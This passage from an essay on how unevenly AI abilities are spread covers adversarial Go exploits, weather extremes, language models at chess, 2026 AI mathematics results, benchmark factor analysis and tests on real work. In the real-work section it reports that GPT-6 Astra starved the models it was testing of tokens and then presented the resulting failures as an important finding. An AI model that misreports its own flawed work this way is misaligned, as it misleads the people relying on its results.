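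Results for wind varied more. Three of the four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based one at the record threshold, but two of these lost their lead on more extreme winds at longer ranges. The fourth, a smaller version of GenCast called GenCast-mini, did worse throughout. Neither study tested rainfall or AIFS, ECMWF's own AI model.

Even GraphCast, from the older generation of AI models, predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024. Zhang and colleagues mention that this may be because the storm resembled earlier extremes in other regions. A single network forecasts for the whole globe, so a temperature that is new to London may already be in its training data from Madrid. A local record is therefore an imperfect sign of distribution shift. Distribution shift can also occur without a record, since an unfamiliar pattern of winds and pressure need not break one.

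### Searching adversaries and natural extremes

An adversary can prove that a weakness exists but cannot show how often it matters. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before they did, so it must have come up very rarely by chance. Once people knew the pattern, one person could use it to win more than nine games in ten. A rare weakness can therefore be decisive when somebody profits from causing it, which Wang and colleagues say could happen in automated financial trading.

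Weather records, by contrast, show how often a kind of hard case occurs and how large the errors are, but only for events that happened in the year studied. The atmosphere also doesn't adapt to a model's mistakes, so a fix should last longer than it does in Go. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data, and report that the AI model FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included them. The closed freeway lanes that Waymo's cars handled badly are more like the weather case than KataGo's, since nobody arranged them to make the software fail.

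Whether such failures show that a system is not superhuman depends on the human standard. The weather studies cannot settle the question because they compare AI with physics-based models and include no human forecasters. KataGo still outplays everyone in ordinary games, and Shin needs only a two-stone handicap against it, which suggests a clear but finite lead. But it is not better than every person under every style of play, because an expert far below Shin's level can beat it repeatedly. Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard called human robustness, under which nobody should be able to lead the program into a losing blunder that a person would not make. None of the Go programs they defended met it. Capability can evidently be very uneven within a single game, so sorting AI's strengths by domain, as the unevenness claim does, leaves out some of its worst weaknesses.

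## General models compared with specialised systems on the same tasks

The specialised systems described so far competed mostly with people, older programs or each other, so their results provide little evidence for the specialist claim. Several domains now allow a direct comparison with general models. Chess and mathematics both have clear rules and reliable checks, yet the results of the comparison are opposite in the two domains.

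### Language models at chess

A language model plays chess by reading the moves or the position as text and writing its next move. Unlike Stockfish, it has no built-in board, so it has to work out from the text where the pieces stand, and it may write an illegal move.

In 2025 most language models played chess worse than casual players. *LLM CHESS* (2025) matched them against Dragon 1, an engine whose adjustable skill levels have estimated ratings on Chess.com's scale. The site's 63 million players had an average rating of 611, and the highest rating was Magnus Carlsen's, at 2839. The only model rated above the average was OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In *ChessArena* (2026), 13 models played more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players, and some lost to an opponent that chose moves at random.

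The best-known contest is Game Arena, a platform run by Google's data-science site Kaggle. Eight models from six companies played a knockout chess exhibition there in August 2025, and o3 won. A knockout of that size proves little, so the organisers based their ranking on a separate round-robin. According to Chessdom, each pair of models played more than 40 games, using only text, with no tools and no check on whether a move was legal. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* later ranked Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash at the top, well above the Gemini 2.5 models. Language models made real progress within a few months, but ranking them against each other doesn't show how far they are from a chess engine.

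Illegal moves remained a problem in 2026. *ChessBench* (2026), a report that lists Claude as its author, found that Claude Opus chose a legal move only 8% of the time, or 73% when the testers supplied a list of the legal moves. The improvement suggests that the model's main difficulty was keeping track of the board. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model still chose illegal moves about a quarter of the time even with the list.

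With more help, the best models play chess respectably. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), each model played against Stockfish limited to a set rating, choosing its moves from candidates that Stockfish had drawn from its own top 20. Over 20 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished about level with an opponent rated 2200, the rating of a strong club player. Several other models did about as badly as random play against an opponent rated 1320. Gemini's result overstates its unaided strength, because Stockfish, a specialised program, had already removed the illegal moves and many of the blunders.

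Suppose Gemini nevertheless deserves a rating of 2200. Chessdom reports that Stockfish has passed 3700, so the Elo formula gives Gemini an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((3700 − 2200)/400)) ≈ 0.00018,

or about one point in 5,600 games. The number is only a rough guide, as it was for Carlsen, and later models may have narrowed the gap. It is still about twice the rating gap between Stockfish and Carlsen.

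The design of language models does not prevent them from playing chess well. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) trained a Llama-type network, originally designed for text, on chess alone. Its estimated rating was 2630, higher than that of most grandmasters, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general model from 2023, had an estimated 1750. Narrower training also helps a general model. *ChessArena* gave Qwen3-8B, a small general model, further training on chess, and its performance came close to that of much larger reasoning models. *ChessQA* (2025) describes an earlier test in which models with extra chess training beat companies' general models at picking the best move.

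Chess therefore provides about as strong evidence as any domain could that specialised systems outperform general ones. However, developers have put much more effort into the specialised systems. Stockfish's developers have worked only on chess for years, while an AI company gains little by making its chatbot play at grandmaster level.

### Mathematics moves to general models

In 2024 the leading AI systems in competition mathematics were specialised. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry handled only geometry. A language model suggested points and lines to add to the diagram, and a separate program worked out what followed from them. AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It learned much as AlphaZero did, using Lean's proof checks in place of game results.

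AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the main mathematics contest for school pupils. Their score of 28 out of 42 would have earned a silver medal, one point below gold. But people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

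A year later, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. The OpenAI team told Scientific American that it had begun preparing a model only a few months before the contest and had chosen a general-purpose system. Google's model was a version of Gemini rather than a specialised theorem prover, but it was not purely general, because Google had also given it a selected collection of solved problems and advice on tackling Olympiad questions.

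Research problems are harder for AI than Olympiad problems, because nobody knows in advance whether a short solution exists. In February 2026 OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems and judged at least five of its proofs likely to be correct. It had also believed a sixth proof was correct, but that one turned out to be wrong. Progress after that was very fast.

| 2026 | Result | System | Human direction and computing |
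|---|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | OpenAI's internal general-purpose reasoning model | One of a set of problems used to test the model |
| July | Proof of the cycle double cover conjecture | GPT-5.6 Sol, a public language model | A prompt that told the model not to give up |
| August | Ten problems with no progress for at least a decade | Internal version of OpenAI's general model Astra | Under $2,000 of computing for each solution |
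| September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid motion | About 10,000 agents running an internal OpenAI model | Staff divided the agents into groups and shared findings between them |
| October | Results on 372 open problems | Internal OpenAI model | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each, on average |
| October | Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory | An OpenAI language model | Five physicists and mathematicians checked that the theorem was the right one |
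| November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Claude, a general language model | About six weeks of work with an expert in number theory |

None of these came from a system like AlphaProof. OpenAI (2026) is most explicit about the unit distance result, which it attributes to a model neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies. There is less public evidence about the model behind the Yang–Mills proof. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) calls the proof an "LLM produced result", which rules out a pure theorem prover but does not show how much mathematical training the model had.

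That doubt applies to all the internal models, since OpenAI does not publish their training data, but the public models provide a useful check. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI timed the cycle double cover proof to the full release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that its customers use for everything else. After OpenAI announced its ten results in August, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, reported that the public model Claude Fable had reproduced about half of them within 24 hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* adds that Fable had only a generic prompt and no internet access. Most of the results can therefore be explained without assuming that OpenAI has a secret model specialised in mathematics.

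### Why breadth helped in mathematics

The unit distance problem shows one way in which breadth can help. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The best arrangements came from a square grid and gave

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero, and most mathematicians thought that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is fixed and doesn't shrink. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

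Erdős's grid corresponds to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce many more unit distances. Number theorists already knew the tools for building such systems, but geometers had not expected to need them. TensorFeed, a site that collects AI news, argues that a system trained only on geometry would have had no reason to try those tools, and one trained only on number theory would have had no reason to arrange points on a plane.

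The argument for general models is more persuasive when the alternative is a system specialised in geometry than when it is one specialised in mathematics as a whole. Knowledge outside mathematics, such as recipes or case law, presumably contributed nothing to the proof. It required knowledge of several branches of mathematics at once, which a system trained only on mathematics could also have learned.

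The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also drew on many fields. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. This function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had improved a related result but could not settle the hypothesis itself. Alpöge worked on the hypothesis with Claude from 6 October to 16 November. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the argument descends from a method for simpler number systems, which uses polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated vanishing. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it through a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

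*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between the repeated, expert-guided work on the Riemann proof and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Most of the October results are therefore clearer evidence of what a model can do alone than the Riemann proof, which a general model produced with a human specialist.

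Chess and mathematics both have excellent verifiers, so verification can't explain why specialised systems win at chess and general models win at mathematics. Three differences between the fields seem more important. Language models are already trained on mathematics textbooks and papers, whereas a chess engine's strength comes from searching enormous numbers of positions. Ideas from one branch of mathematics can also help in another, as they did in the unit distance proof, but little outside chess helps anyone calculate an exchange of pieces. And AI companies have invested heavily in mathematical reasoning.

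None of the 2026 results compared general and specialised systems on equal terms. Nobody has reported letting a dedicated theorem prover produce 130 billion tokens (pieces of text), as OpenAI's agents did on Navier–Stokes. A specialised system with that budget might do as well or better. But the best results in mathematics have so far come from general models, which counts against the case for specialised systems.

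The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, warned after the August results that success in mathematics may not carry over to cancer research or military strategy, where practice problems are scarce and answers are not clearly right or wrong. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026) makes a similar point, grouping mathematics with coding and weather forecasting as fields with plentiful data and fast, clear feedback. General models lead in mathematics and coding, while specialised models lead in weather forecasting.

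### Weather and proteins

An open question in weather forecasting is how broad a specialised model should be. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's Aurora, which was first trained on more than a million hours of varied weather and climate data. The researchers then trained separate versions for four tasks. Aurora did at least as well as agencies' existing physics-based forecasts on 74% of the measures for air pollution, 86% for ocean waves and 92% for fine-grained weather. It also predicted tropical cyclone tracks better than seven forecasting centres.

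Aurora also beat GraphCast, which forecasts only the weather, on 94% of the measures they had in common. Much of the difference may come from Aurora's size rather than its breadth, since it has 1.3 billion parameters and GraphCast has about 37 million. Aurora's breadth is also modest, because air, waves and pollution obey related physics. It is still a specialist compared with a chatbot, since it cannot do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter.

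A language model is badly suited to computing a global weather forecast itself. AI weather models commonly represent the weather at a single moment as 69 quantities at each of about 1.04 million points on the globe, or about 72 million numbers. Even at one token per number, a language model would have to read 72 million tokens and write as many again for every six-hour step of the forecast. It makes far more sense for the language model to run a weather model and explain the result.

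In protein structure prediction, too, dedicated systems such as AlphaFold 3 still appear to lead. A general model can suggest which protein to study, run AlphaFold and interpret the result, but AlphaFold predicts the structure.

### Driving and robots

Developers of driverless cars have started to build on general models. In 2024 Waymo introduced EMMA, a research system that it built by training Gemini further on driving. EMMA took in camera images and produced a path for the car, the positions of nearby objects and a map of the road. Training it on all three tasks together improved its performance on each. But it could process only a few images at a time, didn't use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power.

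Waymo's later design uses a fast component to combine the readings from all the sensors and a slower one, based on Gemini, to interpret unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. Large models train smaller ones that can run inside the car. Waymo has not published crash rates with and without the Gemini component, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer it makes the cars. Waymo's cars handled closed lanes and hand signals badly in 2026, although broad knowledge ought to help with both.

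Robotics has produced a more direct comparison, in which general knowledge helped with tasks outside the specialist's training data. Google DeepMind trained a robot controller called RT-1 on demonstrations by robots. For its successor, RT-2 (2023), the researchers started with a general model already trained on images and text from the web, then trained it further to produce robot movements. The two did about equally well on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar objects and settings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and RT-1 32%.

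*Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a collaboration between robotics laboratories, tested another kind of breadth by pooling data from 22 types of robot. In laboratories with little data of their own, a small controller trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often than the laboratory's own method. In laboratories with plenty of data, it did no better than the same controller trained only on local data. A much larger controller, built on a general model, beat both. These results fit the earlier arguments about scarce data and limited network capacity.

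These experiments are evidence against training a robot only on its own task. They are weaker evidence against specialisation, because RT-2 was no longer simply a general model after being trained to move an arm.

### Systems that are both

RT-2 and EMMA began as general models and became more specialised through fine-tuning, as Qwen3-8B did for chess. Their success depends on both the general model and the extra training. RT-2 could not control a robot at all without the robot data, and it would presumably lose its advantage in new settings without the web data.

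Routing inside general models also complicates the comparison with specialised systems. Many language models now contain a large number of sub-networks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, for instance, uses about 5 billion of its roughly 120 billion parameters at a time. Goldfeder and colleagues would count this as a form of specialisation, but an expert need not correspond to any subject that a person would recognise. Despite being divided into experts, GPT-OSS played chess no better than chance in the test with candidate moves.

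General models can also build specialised programs. One example comes from the verification of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lean uses a small program called a kernel to check each step of a proof. Because a fault in the kernel might let a false proof through, the volunteers who verified the proof ran several kernels, including one called con-leche. Claude wrote con-leche, according to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), a report on a Chinese business news site. The program can only check proofs, but it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false one.

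The verification did not depend only on con-leche, the checking program written by Claude, which had also helped find the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists Lean's official kernel and several checkers that other people wrote in different programming languages, all of which also accepted the proof. The volunteers used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem was the real Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement with the same name.

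The best proof checker is still a narrow program, which supports the specialist claim. This will probably stay true, since nobody would want a chatbot to judge a proof in place of a kernel check. But the claim is much weaker if a general model can write the narrow program when one is needed. The language models that rewrote parts of a routing solver in the contest described earlier did something similar. In such cases the specialised program performs best, but much of the skill that produced it is general.

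This also makes a specialised system's lead a weaker guide to the future. When each specialised system took a team of engineers several years to build, AI could stay weak for a long time in a domain that had no such team. If general agents can build specialised programs cheaply, the supply of engineers matters less, and data, testing and access to the physical world are more likely to limit progress.

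### Cost per answer

A general model may cost much more to run than a specialist, even where it can match the specialist's accuracy. *ChessArena* (2025 preprint) allowed reasoning models up to 16,384 tokens per response. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a model that used the whole allowance would cost about 16 cents a move, or $6.50 for a 40-move game. Stockfish plays far better, and running it for one second a move on a 50-watt laptop uses about a hundredth of a cent of electricity over the same game.

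A specialist also has to be built, which can tip the balance the other way. If it costs D to develop and c_s per answer, while the general model costs c_g per answer, the specialist becomes cheaper after

N = D / (c_g − c_s)

answers. A system that cost $1 million and saved 16 cents a time would pay for itself after about 6 million answers. A parcel company or a weather centre can reach that number easily. A mathematician who wants one theorem proved cannot, and this is another reason for general models to do well in research, where every problem is different.

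The cost of a mathematical result is hard to state because published figures can leave out failed attempts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says its October results took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. But the model attempted about 4,000 problems to get results on 372, or nearly 11 attempts per result. If failures cost as much as successes, the range becomes about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. OpenAI counts only 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which makes about 17 attempts per full solution. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, noticed the same omission in August, when OpenAI gave the price of its ten successes without saying how many failures it had paid for.

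The hardest problems take far more computation. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports using 130 billion output tokens over about 88 hours. Leech and colleagues estimate 1 to 20 million tokens for an average October result, so Navier–Stokes took at least 6,500 times as many. Using that many tokens hardly matters for a problem that had been open for about 90 years, but it would matter a great deal in a job like weather forecasting, which has to be repeated every six hours.

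## Measurements of how evenly general models' abilities are spread

General models lead in mathematics and play poor chess, but two domains are too few to show an overall pattern. Researchers who compare many models with each other mostly find that a model that does well on one test also does well on the rest. The same models can still have the very large gaps between abilities that researchers find when they compare models with people.

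### One shared component in test scores

The statistical method comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability lay behind the scores. The method he founded, factor analysis, starts with a table that has a row for each person or AI model and a column for each test. The researcher calculates the correlation between every pair of columns, which is 1 if the two scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. Principal component analysis, a related method, uses these correlations to find the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the variation in the table as possible. This sum is the first component. The researcher then removes it and repeats the process on the remaining variation.

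If n tests all have the same correlation r with each other, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The first principal component of 12 unrelated tests explains 1/12, or 8%, of the variance in scores. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, it explains 54%. Psychologists typically find 40–60% when they test people.

The research group Epoch AI found much the same for AI models. In its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half the variation in scores, and tests of science, programming and mathematics all have similar weights in it. Some models had only eight real scores, and Epoch AI estimated the missing ones from similar cases, so the table may look more orderly than it would with complete data.

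Epoch AI also combines 39 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind it, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.1, a model whose capability is 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%. The formula assumes that capability varies along a single dimension, so the evidence for that has to come from how closely real scores follow the curves.

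Epoch AI found a similar result with a simpler method, comparing how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between categories. A coding test therefore predicts the ranking on a mathematics test almost as well as another mathematics test does. But some of these benchmarks cover models released years apart, and newer models are better at nearly everything, so the correlations partly reflect overall progress over time. Correlations among models released in the same month would be more informative, and probably lower.

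Other studies have found different numbers of components. In 2023, David Ilić found one general factor that explained 85% of the variation among more than a thousand language models, while Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* treats the conflict as a sign that the method's preconditions have not yet been met. One precondition is a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to build such a set for people.

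Epoch AI's data also contain a weaker second component, of borderline statistical significance. Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and carrying out office tasks, and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. It uses this pattern to compare two explanations of the first component. Models might have one underlying ability that raises every score when it improves, or many separate abilities that rise together because companies pay to improve all of them at once. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. Epoch AI regards this as slight evidence for separate abilities.

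Later models also have different strengths. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a version of the index for mathematics and 164 on one for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). These differences are small on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. The later GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx, a test with 206 tasks from 11 fields such as chip design, law and biology, but did badly at software engineering (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

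If companies have to pay for each ability separately, a general model resembles a collection of specialists that share one network, and it is strongest where companies have invested most, as Karpathy suggested.

### Why correlations can miss large gaps

Suppose three models and an average person take two tests.

| | Mathematics | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 5% |
| Model B | 60% | 10% |
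| Model C | 80% | 15% |
| Average person | 30% | 90% |

Among the models, the correlation is exactly 1, and one component explains all the variation. Yet every model is better than the person at mathematics and very bad at the puzzles. A correlation depends only on how far each score is from its column's average, so it does not measure the gap between the columns. Adding the person to the table changes the correlation from 1 to −0.6.

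This also explains an apparent conflict between Epoch AI's results and the views of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. Epoch AI's correlations predict which of two models will do better on a new test, while Mitchell is concerned with inferring a model's competence at one task from its success at another. Employers routinely make that inference about people. Passing the bar exam is a good sign of a person's other legal skills, but it is weaker evidence of a language model's, because the model may have memorised a large part of the internet.

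One of her examples is an arithmetic problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then double the first number, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the kiwis' size is irrelevant. Researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant details like this. The extra clause would rarely mislead a person who can do the arithmetic. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, so her examples are better evidence about how to interpret a test than about what AI can do now.

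The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel go further in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They build on the work of Susan Schneider, who rejects the common view that AI advances in a single line from narrow programs through human level to superintelligence. She describes "savant" systems, which are far above people in some areas and far below them in others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many environments, and argue that any weighting of those goals into one number is arbitrary. They call AI's intelligence strange because it can combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, even within one domain, so a system that makes silly mistakes may still have great general ability, and one with a high IQ score may lack it.

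Epoch AI's first component doesn't refute them, because its weights depend on which benchmarks people have chosen to build. A table with more tests of vision or long-term memory would produce a different measure of "general capability". A single score like this can still help predict how a new model will rank on similar tests, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a model can do a particular job.

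### Profiles of ability compared with people

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, including Ethan Mollick, ran in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 product-development tasks, consultants who had GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. The researchers also designed a business analysis task that looked no harder but that GPT-4 would probably get wrong. Consultants without AI answered it correctly 84% of the time, compared with 60–70% for those with AI.

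The drop shows that experienced professionals could not tell where the model was weak. The researchers chose the second task because it was hard for GPT-4, so the experiment does not estimate how common such tasks were in a consultant's work. It also measured people using a model, not the model alone.

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten broad abilities from a standard psychological classification. Each ability was worth up to 10 points, with a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but only 4 for vision. Both models scored 0 for storing new long-term memories. The totals depend on weighting every ability equally. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 a total of zero, and would be the better measure for a job that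 needs all ten abilities.

Morris and colleagues propose a number for unevenness itself. They first convert each score into a distance from the human average:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation,

with a cap at 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's z values. It is zero for a model that is equally far above or below people at everything.

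| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual reasoning (z) | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

By this measure, Gemini became more even within one generation, as its visual reasoning caught up. Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration, and the tests limit what can be concluded from them. The mathematics test has 15 questions, and a perfect score would give a z-score of only 2.50, so Gemini 3 Pro had little room left to improve. The human comparison groups also differ between tests, since the people who take the mathematics test are strong young mathematicians.

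The cap can also make the index fall when the spread grows. If a model's best ability rises from 3 to 10 standard deviations above people while its worst rises from −1 to 0, the spread grows from 2 to 5, but the capped index falls from 2 to 1.5. Morris and colleagues chose a cap so that extreme scores would not swamp the rest, but with chess engines and weather models, the extreme score is the interesting one.

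### Tests on real work

To get closer to ordinary work than benchmarks do, Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own offices and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. The first round tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). If an employee had submitted any of the work, it would have needed revision or been rejected outright.

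The models did better at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models, and again none of the six met its standard for employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra an average score of 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 a score 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the capabilities index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

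One employer's tasks are a small sample, but the 17-point difference is good evidence that two models with the same general score can differ a lot in practical use. The Remote Labor Index covers more employers. Its tasks are freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 with better supporting software, which means it still fell short on about five projects in six.

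The remaining weaknesses are harder to describe than the old ones. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" AGI, by which he means as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The research was accurate, and he thought it would have taken people months, but the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game. The model did not identify any of these faults itself, though it corrected each one within minutes once he pointed it out.

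A process can be only as good as its worst part, which Mollick calls a bottleneck. He gives the example of a team that used GPT-4.1 to redo 12 systematic reviews of medical research in two days, work that would normally take about 12 years of labour (One Useful Thing). The AI was more accurate than the human reviewers, but it could not email authors for unpublished data. This caused fewer than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to finish the job. A gap too small to affect an average score can therefore still limit what AI does on its own.

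### How long the gaps last

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and the leading models scored below 1%, which made it one of the clearest examples of a task that was easy for people and almost impossible for AI. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

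Part of the jump came from a change in the test conditions. MindStudio, a software company, points out that OpenAI used an adapter that let the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models in its comparison had no such adapter. A person playing the games also remembers the previous move, so the adapter seems fair, but the difference between the two scores does not show how much the model itself improved. ARC Prize described the result as a step change in interactive reasoning but warned against treating it as proof of general intelligence. Even so, one of the widest known gaps between people and AI lasted only six months after researchers found a way to measure it.

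METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons, which can be compared over longer periods. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In July 2025 METR compared horizons on nine benchmarks. The best models had horizons of an hour or more on many tests of coding and reasoning, but only about two minutes when they had to operate a computer through its screen. On most of the benchmarks the horizon was doubling every two to six months. The horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

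If two domains have the same doubling time T, the weaker one trails by a fixed number of months:

lag = T × log₂(H₁ / H₂),

where H₁ and H₂ are the two horizons. Suppose T is 4 months, and the horizons are 64 minutes in one domain and 1 minute in the other. The ratio of 64 is six doublings, so the lag is 24 months.

| Months from now | Stronger domain | Weaker domain | Difference | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
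| 0 | 64 minutes | 1 minute | 63 minutes | 24 months |
| 12 | 8.5 hours | 8 minutes | 8.4 hours | 24 months |
| 24 | 68 hours | 64 minutes | 67 hours | 24 months |

The gap between the domains grows rapidly when measured in hours, but the lag in months and the ratio stay constant. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, argues that capability has no natural unit, so equal steps on a benchmark or an index need not be equal steps in ability. Lag largely avoids this problem because it requires only knowing when each domain reached the same level. It is also what an employer in the weaker domain would want to know.

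The lag stays constant only if both domains improve at the same rate, and the rates often differ. If the weaker domain in the example doubled every 3 months, it would catch up after 72 months. If it doubled every 20 months, about the pace of Tesla's software, it would fall further behind every year.

METR's November 2026 update is more informative about strong domains than weak ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software, with horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation, but did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations that models designed for them useful,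 and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on hard-to-score tasks, but nobody has a doubling time for good judgement, so the size of the lag is unknown.

The record so far supports a weak form of the claim that AI's unevenness will persist. Abilities have stayed uneven through several generations of models, but particular gaps have closed, sometimes within months. Mollick argues that AI companies close such gaps by concentrating on bottlenecks. He calls these "reverse salients", the historian Thomas Hughes's term for the one problem that holds back a whole technical system. Solving one makes many uses possible at once. Better image generation, for instance, suddenly made AI good at producing presentation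 slides.

The choice of tests probably makes unevenness look more persistent than it is. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them. Designers also retire tasks that have become easy. Hong and colleagues, for example, dropped a basic charting task from their October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. If designers keep removing tasks that AI has mastered, their tests will always show something it cannot do. To measure how long unevenness lasts, researchers would have to fix a broad list of tasks in advance, including physical ones, and keep scoring all of them for years.

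## Past forecasts drawn from narrow systems, and how they fared

Old forecasts are a partial substitute for such a list, because anyone can check a forecast that named an ability and a year. Many forecasters drew conclusions about AI as a whole from what a specialised program could or could not do.

### Chess as a test of general intelligence

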